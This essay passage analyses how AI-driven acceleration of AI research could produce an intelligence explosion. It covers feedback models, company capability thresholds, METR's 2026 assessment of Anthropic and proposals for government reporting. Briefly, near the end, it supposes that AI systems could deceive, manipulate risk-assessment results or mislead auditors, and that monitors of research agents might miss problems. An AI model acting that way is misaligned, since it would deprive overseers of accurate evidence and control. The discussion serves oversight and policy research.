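Some scales can go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. A system that makes a mistake in one task out of 100 completes an average of 100 tasks between mistakes. If it makes a mistake in one out of 1,000, the average is 1,000, and if it never makes a mistake, the average is infinite. Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. A model with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of task in METR's test without fail, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity. If the curve of time horizons suddenly turned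 vertical, that would therefore be weak evidence of an intelligence explosion.

### Why the initial jump can matter more than the returns

The returns to research effort, *r*, can be misleading for years when considered alone, though forecasters often concentrate on it. A comparison of two imaginary laboratories shows this. Both have fully automated their research and have a β of 0.5, and efficiency at both was tripling every year before automation.

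The Sprinter has an *r* of only 0.8, so its progress slows down over time, but automation first triples its pace. The Climber has an *r* of 1.5, so its progress keeps speeding up, but automation gives it no initial jump. The same equation that gave the time to a tenfold speed-up gives their total gains in efficiency:

| Time since automation | Old pace | Sprinter (*r* = 0.8, pace triples) | Climber (*r* = 1.5, no jump) |
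|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3-fold | 17-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 2 years | 9-fold | 160-fold | 24-fold |
| 3 years | 27-fold | 970-fold | 1,040-fold |
| 3.5 years | 47-fold | 2,100-fold | 440,000-fold |

The Climber's progress becomes faster than the Sprinter's after about 21 months, but the Climber takes almost three years to catch up. Until then, the Sprinter has the more capable AI, even though its feedback fails the test for self-sustaining acceleration. Many of the dangers of fast progress could arrive during those three years. Forethought accordingly accepts that an intelligence explosion could happen without any later acceleration, if replacing people with AI made progress fast enough.

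Half a year after catching up, the Climber is about 200 times ahead. A laboratory with both an *r* of 1.5 and a tripled pace would make a 1,040-fold gain in its first year, while the Climber takes three years to make the same gain. A forecaster therefore needs estimates of both the initial speed-up and the returns, and which one matters more depends on how far ahead they are forecasting.

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden ran simulations that combined these two quantities with the distance to the plateau, drawing each input from a range of plausible values. Their overall guess was a 60 per cent chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten years' worth. A year of AI progress here includes what growing compute normally contributes, although only software improves in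 the simulations.

Three years of total progress is a 1,728-fold gain in effective compute, so even the laboratory with both advantages would fall short in its first year. Gaining that much in a year would require a bigger initial jump, higher returns or both. The simulations also depend on a guess about the plateau, which Davidson and Houlden based on interviews about how far efficiency could rise above the human brain's. A wider range would give more weight to the most dramatic explosions. Their intermediate answer is a reasonable summary of what these models imply, but the percentages are judgements rather than measured frequencies.

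### Crossing the threshold without noticing

One might hope that the start of self-sustaining acceleration would at least be easy to see. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains why it may not be. He describes the feedback with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the number of people each patient infects:

reproduction number = (gain in research productivity × share of the gain that gets through) / rate at which progress gets harder

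Suppose a small improvement in AI could raise research productivity by 3 per cent. Only half of this gain reaches the next model, because some AI-generated ideas fail their tests and others wait for a reviewer. The same improvement also uses up easy ideas, which lowers productivity by 1 per cent. The reproduction number is then 3 × 0.5 / 1 = 1.5. Above 1, an extra improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds, and below 1 its effects fade. Cunningham and colleagues' product test is a closely related condition, but Burtsev adds the delay before an improvement leads to better research.

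This delay limits how quickly an extra gain can grow. If the reproduction number is 2 and a round takes six months, an extra gain can at most double every six months, however much research the laboratory does in the meantime. If the number is 1.05, the gain grows by at most 5 per cent a round and takes at least seven years to double. So when a laboratory's number rises from 0.95 to 1.05, its progress becomes self-amplifying but looks almost the same as before.

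Progress can also be fast without crossing the threshold. In the simplest version of the model, a laboratory that hires more people and buys more chips makes faster progress, but its reproduction number stays the same because the extra research brings improvements sooner and uses up the easy ideas sooner in the same proportion.

Burtsev runs several scenarios in which progress gets harder as AI approaches a fixed frontier. He places broadly human-level AI halfway to the frontier and superintelligence 80 per cent of the way. Each round takes six months, and the scenarios differ only in how much improvements in AI help research. The peak reproduction numbers below follow from his formula.

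| Scenario | Peak reproduction number | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.2 | 21 | 53 |
| Weak self-amplification | 1.06 | 13 | 12 |
| Temporary take-off | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With smooth scaling, the feedback never sustains itself, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. With weak self-amplification, the feedback number is above 1 only from about 11 to 30 per cent of the way to the frontier. This self-amplifying period ends well before AI reaches human level, but progress stays ahead of where it would be without feedback. The period between human-level AI and superintelligence shrinks to a few months only in the rapid transition.

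The dates mean little, because Burtsev matched the case without feedback to a survey of experts whose median date for human-level AI was 2050, and he chose the strength of the feedback to produce different kinds of behaviour, since nobody has measured it. The more durable result is that the threshold of 1 is a poor guide to when people would notice something, because what they notice depends on how far above 1 the number rises, how long it stays there and how long each round takes.

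### Taller steps and shorter steps

The length of a round matters even more for whether a finite-time singularity is possible. Jones's equation predicts one whenever *r* is above 1, and for the Climber it comes about 3.6 years after automation. But the equation assumes that every improvement immediately helps produce the next, whereas a real laboratory has to design, train and test a model before the model can help.

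Ord therefore replaces the smooth curve with a staircase. Each step is one round of feedback, with its height showing the gain in capability and its length showing the generation time. The staircase gets steeper if the gains get larger or the generation times get shorter.

The first way growth could speed up is for each improvement to be larger than the last. Suppose capability starts at 2, each round takes three months, and each new system's capability is the square of the previous one's. Capability reaches 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in the first year, and after two years it is a 78-digit number. This is faster than any exponential growth, because the percentage gain increases every round. Capability is still finite after two years, though, because there have been only eight rounds and each added a finite amount. If the time per round is fixed, the same is true at every date, no matter how fast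 the improvements grow.

Suppose each round of improvement adds one point of capability, but the first round takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. All the rounds together take four years, so capability passes every finite number before the end of the fourth year, even though each round adds the same amount. The physicist Ray Solomonoff described an explosion of this kind in 1985, in which AI systems doing research double the speed of computers and so halve the time they need for the next doubling.

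Ord proves that a finite-time singularity in this kind of model requires both of the following:

- The rounds get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a limited time.
- The gains add up to more than any fixed limit if the rounds go on forever.

A singularity requires both conditions to hold. If the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their lengths shrink towards zero, but too slowly for the total to be finite. There is then no singularity, even if each round brings a vastly larger improvement than the last.

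Real generation times are very unlikely to be able to shrink enough. In Solomonoff's example, the tenth round would have to take 34 hours and the twentieth two minutes. Ord notes that some loops in AI development take only seconds, as when an agent rewrites the software around its own model, but he expects the gains from such a loop to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Better pretraining takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

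Growth can still be extremely fast without becoming infinite. Suppose no round in Solomonoff's example can take less than a week. The first seven doublings still take just under four years, and after that growth is exponential, with capability doubling every week, or 52 times a year.

The Climber gives a less extreme test. If its growth rate changes only when a new model starts work at the end of each three-month round, efficiency is about 7,000 times its starting value after three and a half years, instead of 440,000 times. But efficiency still passes Forethought's plateau of 10^13 after about four and a quarter years, only about seven months after the smooth equation reaches infinity. If each round takes a year, it passes the plateau in the sixth year. A fixed generation time therefore delays this explosion by months or a couple of years, but the plateau is what eventually stops it.

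In the course Ord thinks most plausible, progress starts as a human-speed exponential. As AI takes over, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs, which is the abrupt part of the explosion in this account. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then levels off as AI approaches some limit. That limit could lie well below the best possible intelligence, for example because training data is scarce or because neural networks have limited capabilities.

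Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. If some measure of intelligence grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after, this would indicate an approaching singularity under many economic models. Yet if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year and never become infinite. He adds that whether there is a true singularity may not matter much for safety, since AI that only made progress ten times as fast would already fit a decade of progress into each year.

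### Growth spurts

Progress could also speed up sharply and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues consider such growth spurts very likely, and illustrate them with two processes that are both necessary for training. Suppose each uses 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, a 1.8-fold gain in overall efficiency. Another tenfold improvement cuts the total only to 50.5, a further gain of 9 per cent. Training can't become more than twice as efficient as it was at the start until someone improves the other process.

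The feedback weakens as the process that AI can improve becomes more efficient. At the start, a 1 per cent gain in that process raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent. After a tenfold improvement, the same gain adds 0.09 per cent, and after a second tenfold improvement it adds 0.01 per cent. A loop that could sustain itself at the start could therefore fall below the threshold within one or two generations of models, even if AI remains equally good at its own part of the work.

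A sudden speed-up could be the start of an explosion, or it could come from one kind of improvement that will soon be used up. The two would look alike at first. An explosion would be more likely if the gains were spreading to parts of AI development where AI had previously been of little help.

Several spurts could also follow one another. If AI learned to improve the second process just as the first ran out of room for improvement, progress would continue almost without a pause. Burtsev describes a similar pattern on a larger scale. In his model, a new architecture or scientific insight can move the frontier outwards and start another period of self-amplification, so an explosion could consist of bursts with slower stretches between them.

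### The case for a sudden threshold

The models discussed so far are based on the assumption that research ability improves smoothly. The strongest argument for an abrupt explosion is that this assumption is wrong, because a small change in an AI system could bring a very large change in what the system can do.

*If Anyone Builds It* uses human evolution as its main evidence. Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same parts, and people have no special module for engineering. The main anatomical difference is that human brains are three or four times as large. Brains grew gradually in our ancestors, yet only humans have been to the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that our ancestors crossed at least one threshold, and that AI probably has thresholds too.

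Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that nobody knows where these thresholds are. The decisive change in humans might have been language, abstract thought or several abilities that all had to be good enough at once. AI systems might lack just one piece, such as long-term memory or the ability to keep learning, and improve dramatically once they have it. If so, a long record of steady progress on benchmarks would offer little reassurance, because it would not show how close AI systems were to gaining that piece. Yudkowsky and Soares think a fast take-off is fairly likely, but their wider claim that superintelligence would kill everyone does not depend on it.

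Christiano's 2018 essay offers one of several replies to the evolutionary argument. Christiano, who expects AI's help with research to grow gradually, argued that natural selection had hardly rewarded chimpanzees for the abilities behind science and technology, so large gains in those abilities could go unrealised until circumstances changed and selection began to favour them. AI companies constantly look for useful abilities, so they should find such gains earlier and in smaller steps.

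Culture also explains part of the gap. Modern humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years and relied on stone tools for most of that time. They reached the moon by accumulating knowledge over many generations, with brains much like those of their distant ancestors. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that AI systems have had some of this knowledge from the beginning, so the thresholds that mattered for people might not matter for AI.

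AI models have also grown far more than brains did. The supplement's figures put GPT-2 at 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-4 at an estimated 1.8 trillion, or about five successive fourfold increases. The total effect was very large, but no single increase produced a gap like the one between chimpanzees and people. These replies make the comparison with evolution weak evidence for a threshold at any particular size. They do not show that AI already has every ability it needs, and today's models still struggle to learn from experience the way people do.

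Yudkowsky made a more general argument in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He argued that a self-improving system grows steadily only if its returns diminish at almost exactly the right rate, and he thought it unlikely that AI progress would fall within the narrow range between dying out and exploding. He added that hominid brains had kept improving under fairly constant pressure from natural selection, which suggested that returns did not diminish steeply.

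A small difference in *r* would matter much more to anyone living through the process than the equations suggest. With β at 0.5 and efficiency initially tripling every year, the pace doubles in about four and a half years if *r* is 1.2, and halves in about nine if *r* is 0.8. If automation first triples the pace, these times shrink to one and a half and three years. Either course would look fairly steady for some time, and several published central estimates of *r* fall between these two values. Yudkowsky's argument is more persuasive if *r* turns out to be 2 or 3, which the data do not exclude.

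Hanson replied that intelligence consists of many separate skills and tools. He doubted that one project could improve all of them faster than the rest of the world, because innovators copy one another and trade what they have made. Still, he wrote in the same year that the world economy, which doubled about every 15 years, might double every week to month after the next great transition. Much of the dispute was thus about whether a single project would get far ahead of everyone else.

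The spread of improvements could even strengthen the feedback. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8 from their own work and gain another 0.3 from each other's. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but their combined reproduction number is 1.1. In one of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, three groups that are each below 1 share their advances freely and go from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while three secretive laboratories, one of which starts exactly at 1, take 6.1 years. If Hanson is right about how innovations spread, the benefits may be spread across several companies, but the explosion could be just as fast.

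Burtsev's model also shows how a single breakthrough could strengthen the feedback. In his scenario of weak self-amplification, the reproduction number has fallen to about 0.75 by the time AI reaches human level. If a breakthrough then moved the frontier twice as far from the starting point, the number would jump to about 2.2. The feedback would strengthen immediately, but an extra gain could still grow only 2.2-fold in each six-month round, so the full effect would take several rounds to appear. A breakthrough that also shortened the rounds would be more abrupt. Systems that could keep learning while in use might do this, because their improvements would no longer have to wait for the next training run.

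## Setting a trigger for action

An acceleration in AI research may have no visible starting point, but the people who have to respond to it still need a defined point at which to act. If a company promises to tighten its security once a stated condition holds, an auditor can check whether it holds, which isn't possible if the promise is to act when progress becomes "too fast". Speed limits exist for the same reason. Driving at 71 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than at 69, but a limit of 70 lets drivers and the police agree on who has broken it.

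A fixed threshold also lets a company decide before it has much to lose. A laboratory that has just trained its best model, with rivals close behind, has a strong incentive to conclude that the dangerous point is a little further on. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

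### How three developers word the threshold

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, one of the two ways the company can cross its threshold for automated AI research is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. This criterion tests autonomy, and its cost limit is looser than that of Cunningham and colleagues, who require equal cost before they call research automatable.

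The other way to reach the threshold is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest Anthropic recorded over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to progress. Finally, automated research or engineering must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress would probably speed up further if the trend continued.

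Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding condition. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double that rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year. If training compute still only tripled, efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress.

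In the July revision, Anthropic also decided that AI which only offsets a slowdown would not cross the threshold, because the existing trend might continue. Suppose ideas have become so hard to find that research without AI would run at half its old pace, and AI doubles it. The progress multiplier is 2, but progress is no faster than before. The acceleration test therefore mainly measures speed, though it also includes a forecast of further acceleration. It doesn't hold staff and chips fixed, so a company could meet it without self-sustaining feedback.

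The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. The High level is a test of uplift, which a model meets if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical level requires either a superhuman research scientist or a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

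The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level if developers have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, such as twice as fast. It reaches the automation level if it could do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at a comparable cost. Companies revise these frameworks often, so the wording at OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have changed since 2025.

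| Threshold | Kind of test | What follows from crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: could replace all research staff | Autonomy | Outside review of heavily redacted risk reports; delay only in some competitive situations |
| Anthropic: twofold acceleration, plausibly due to AI | Speed, with further acceleration expected | The same |
| OpenAI, High: a strong assistant for every researcher | Uplift | Stronger security controls |
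| OpenAI, Critical: superhuman research scientist | Autonomy | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, Critical: fivefold pace for several months | Speed | The same |
| Google DeepMind: substantial acceleration, such as twofold | Speed | Recommended security at level 3 of RAND's five-level scale |
| Google DeepMind: could automate any AI research team | Autonomy | Recommended security at level 4 |

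None of these thresholds directly tests for self-sustaining growth. The speed thresholds also differ widely. If AI tripled a laboratory's rate of progress, the laboratory would be past Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds but well short of OpenAI's, which is a fivefold speedup.

### What Anthropic must do after crossing

Crossing Anthropic's threshold does not automatically stop training. In February 2026, the company dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as replacing a binary trigger with more flexible responses. It cites an executive who saw little sense in making unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead".

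Anthropic must still delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor near this level can make such an argument, it must delay until its own protections are at least as good. Neither condition covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, when a company would be under the most pressure to continue. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not promise to.

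The firmest new obligation concerns disclosure. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If a report covers models past the threshold, and redactions prevent readers from judging the overall risk, at least one outside organisation must review it. The reviewers see everything except what the law requires Anthropic to withhold. They must not have a financial interest in the company, and they publish their findings, including any disagreements.

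Anthropic also has plans that it describes as public goals, not hard commitments. It wants to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It recommends that the industry adopt protection that would stop even top-tier states from stealing a model, and insider controls that would bind even a company's chief executive. It says it can't promise to meet those standards alone.

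### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold crossed

In July 2026 Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety document published with a model) that the model was not close to substituting for its researchers and did not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration. By September the question was harder to answer. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic estimated in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 that progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5, and in a later card for a Haiku model put the figure at about 1.7.

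Anthropic still had not declared the threshold crossed. But an estimate of "at least 1.5" doesn't rule out 2, so it could not alone show that the company was below the threshold. Outsiders could compare the estimate with the scores of released models, but not with those of the unreleased models that Anthropic uses for its own research. Mowshowitz notes that the released models' scores alone would also fit a single jump from one model, Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged.

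METR then used internal evidence from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company provided scores for unreleased models, figures on compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR measured capability with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

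METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. If compute and algorithms had contributed equally to progress before, and compute kept growing at the same rate, algorithmic progress would have had to be about 2.8 times as fast to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast.

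Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That is twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These self-reports have all the weaknesses of earlier uplift surveys. But with the illustrative exponent of one third, a 12-fold rise in labour would increase research output only about 2.3-fold, so staff could be right about their productivity even if research has sped up much less.

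Whether this met Anthropic's test depended on how one read the test. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, and Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) gives the researchers' estimate as about 80 per cent. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounted for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18, making the progress multiplier 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. On a strict reading, that falls short of twice the rate expected without AI.

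But Anthropic's test also covers a doubling that the company expects. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, published the day after METR's report, Cotra (2026) concluded from the report and the policy that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report.

Anthropic agreed within days, in a filing for its stock market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company had told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended this statement to say it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.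 Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could say that redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

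Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That danger is real, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. By Mowshowitz's account, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which is one reason to give its judgement some weight.

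### The cost of waiting for proof

Suppose a rule takes effect only after six months of confirmation, and the progress multiplier rises from 2 to 4 in that time at a constant percentage rate. Its average is then (4 − 2)/ln 2, or about 2.9. The progress made before the trigger fires, measured in years at the old pace, is

0.5 × 2.9 ≈ 1.4 years

If effective compute normally grows 12-fold a year, it grows about 36-fold during the wait, instead of the usual 3.5-fold. After the trigger fires, each month that people spend deciding what to do brings as much further progress as four months did at the old pace.

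A shorter confirmation period or a lower line would reduce the delay. The table uses the example's assumption that the multiplier doubles every six months.

| Confirmation period | Multiplier when a trigger set at 2 fires | Progress while waiting, at the old pace | Line needed for the trigger to fire at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.2 | 2 months | 1.8 |
| 3 months | 2.8 | 7 months | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 4 | 17 months | 1.0 |

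If the multiplier doubled every six months, an institution that needs six months of confirmation would have to begin confirming at 1, before AI had sped up research at all, to respond by the time the multiplier reached 2. If the multiplier doubled once a year, the institution could begin at 1.4.

Measurement error can set off a low trigger. METR had far better data than any regulator, and its confidence interval still ran from 1.5 to 2.8. With the same proportional error, a measured acceleration of 1.4 could be anything from 1.1 to 2.1. A government that halted training at that point might be reacting to a temporary speedup that was about to end, or only to measurement error. False alarms are expensive for the company that stops, and after a few of them people may ignore the next alarm.

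Using averages adds a further delay. METR's figure of 1.9 is an average over a whole year. If the pace rose evenly from its old level during that year, it would have reached 2.8 by the end. If it jumped at the start and then held steady, it would have ended the year at 1.9. Telling these two cases apart requires data from more models, which takes more time.

Late detection has probably happened once already. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier, had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. At 1.9 times the old pace, 16 weeks bring about seven months' worth of progress. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, so the delay probably did little harm. The same delay would matter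 more if progress were faster or the models were more dangerous.

A sensible compromise is to match the strength of the response to the strength of the evidence. Monthly reporting or an outside review is a small burden and easy to reverse, so a measured acceleration of 1.3 or 1.5 could be enough to require either one. Stopping a training run should require better evidence, but the company and the government can prepare for it before that evidence arrives. Anthropic says in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding consequences.

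### Reporting to governments and auditors

Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare their responses in advance, because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. The preparations they suggest include ways to pause particular AI research workloads in data centres and limits on how far capabilities may rise within a given period. To know when to use such powers, governments would need data that only the companies have. Chan and colleagues therefore want policymakers to consider requiring standard reports to governments and third-party auditors, covering:

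- **How likely an explosion is.** Companies would report how far compute, data, hard-to-automate tasks and slow processes such as training runs limit progress. They would also report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI workers.
- **Whether one has begun.** The main indicators are the extent of automation, such as the share of research contributions that AI produces, and the pace of progress, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency.
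- **Whether people are still in control.** Companies would describe how they decide to extend the internal use of AI research systems, how they supervise these systems, where the systems influence high-stakes research decisions, and what incidents have occurred.

Reports can be wrong or selective, so Chan and colleagues also suggest that outsiders could evaluate a new model before a company uses it internally, and that auditors could work inside the company. They compare these auditors to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors at power plants. They think the strictest requirements are most warranted for companies at the frontier of AI research ability, or above some meaningful threshold of that ability.

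No current law seems to require the full set. Chan and colleagues find that existing mandatory schemes either cover internal AI research inadequately or fail to specify indicators. The laws and codes they cite include California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. SB 53 comes fairly close in one respect, because large developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But a company could do that without stating how much AI has sped up its research.

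Anthropic's clearest public statement about its threshold came in a prospectus, where a company is legally liable for misleading investors. Securities law can thus force some disclosure, but it is meant to inform shareholders, and a company that isn't selling shares to the public has no prospectus to amend.

Anthropic has already voluntarily released some of the data on oversight with its automation index. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 agents were running at once on the company's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions, and a second system sent around 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. About 6 per cent of the compute for AI research went to safety work during one week in July.

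These figures are hard to interpret without others to compare them with. A low rate of blocked decisions could mean that agents behave well or that the monitor misses most problems. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* reports that Anthropic has urged other developers to publish similar figures regularly, using a public method, which would at least allow comparisons over time and perhaps between companies.

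### Gaming, rewording and attribution

A company that reports its own speed can influence the result by choosing which benchmarks go into its index, which models to test and when. A company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to report a low figure, while one trying to attract investors may prefer a high one. Regulators could make manipulation harder by comparing several kinds of evidence, as METR did with benchmark scores, compute records, surveys and interviews. A company could fairly easily train a model to do well on a few tests, but it would be harder to make all its internal records fit the same false account.

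AI systems might also distort the evidence. Anthropic warns that by the time a company crosses the threshold, AI may be doing much of the research behind its risk assessments and may be good at deception. It therefore recommends very high standards of evidence, including a careful check of whether an AI system could have manipulated the key results. The company's models could also mislead an auditor who used them to read its logs.

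Companies can also change the threshold, and Anthropic has done so repeatedly. In March 2025 it set separate thresholds for automating entry-level research and for causing dramatic acceleration. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out that a model had reached the lower threshold was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy. The new test was whether AI could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of AI progress, and in July it excluded cases in which AI only offsets a slowdown.

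The timing of the February rewrite invites suspicion, since Anthropic replaced a commitment shortly after finding it hard to show that the commitment did not yet apply. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The April and July changes look more like honest fixes to a vague definition. Anthropic says the threshold should capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement" and has been hard to put into practice. It also publishes a list of changes with each version, so outsiders can see them.

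Rewording a threshold matters more once laws refer to the company frameworks that contain it. GovAI notes that these frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. If a law requires a company to follow its own framework, the company can loosen its legal duty by editing the text. A legislature could prevent this by writing the threshold into the law, but it would then be slow to correct a bad definition. As a compromise, the law could require an independent body to approve changes and keep the old threshold in force until it does.

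The hardest part to audit is how much of the acceleration is due to AI, because that depends on the human-only baseline. METR thinks that other causes played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, but that AI accounts for most of it now. McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much. Anthropic requires only that a large AI contribution be plausible, so it doesn't have to wait for proof, but reasonable people could still disagree about whether the condition is met.

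A government could avoid the dispute by basing its threshold on the pace of progress, whatever the cause. If the concern is that society has too little time to adapt, twice the progress in a year is a problem whether it comes from AI workers or from new data centres. Such a rule would sometimes be triggered because a company had bought more chips. The cause matters more for predicting what comes next, since a speed-up from a single large purchase may fade, while one from AI research could keep growing. A government could therefore use pace to trigger reporting and emergency preparations, and use evidence about the cause only when deciding whether to limit further training.
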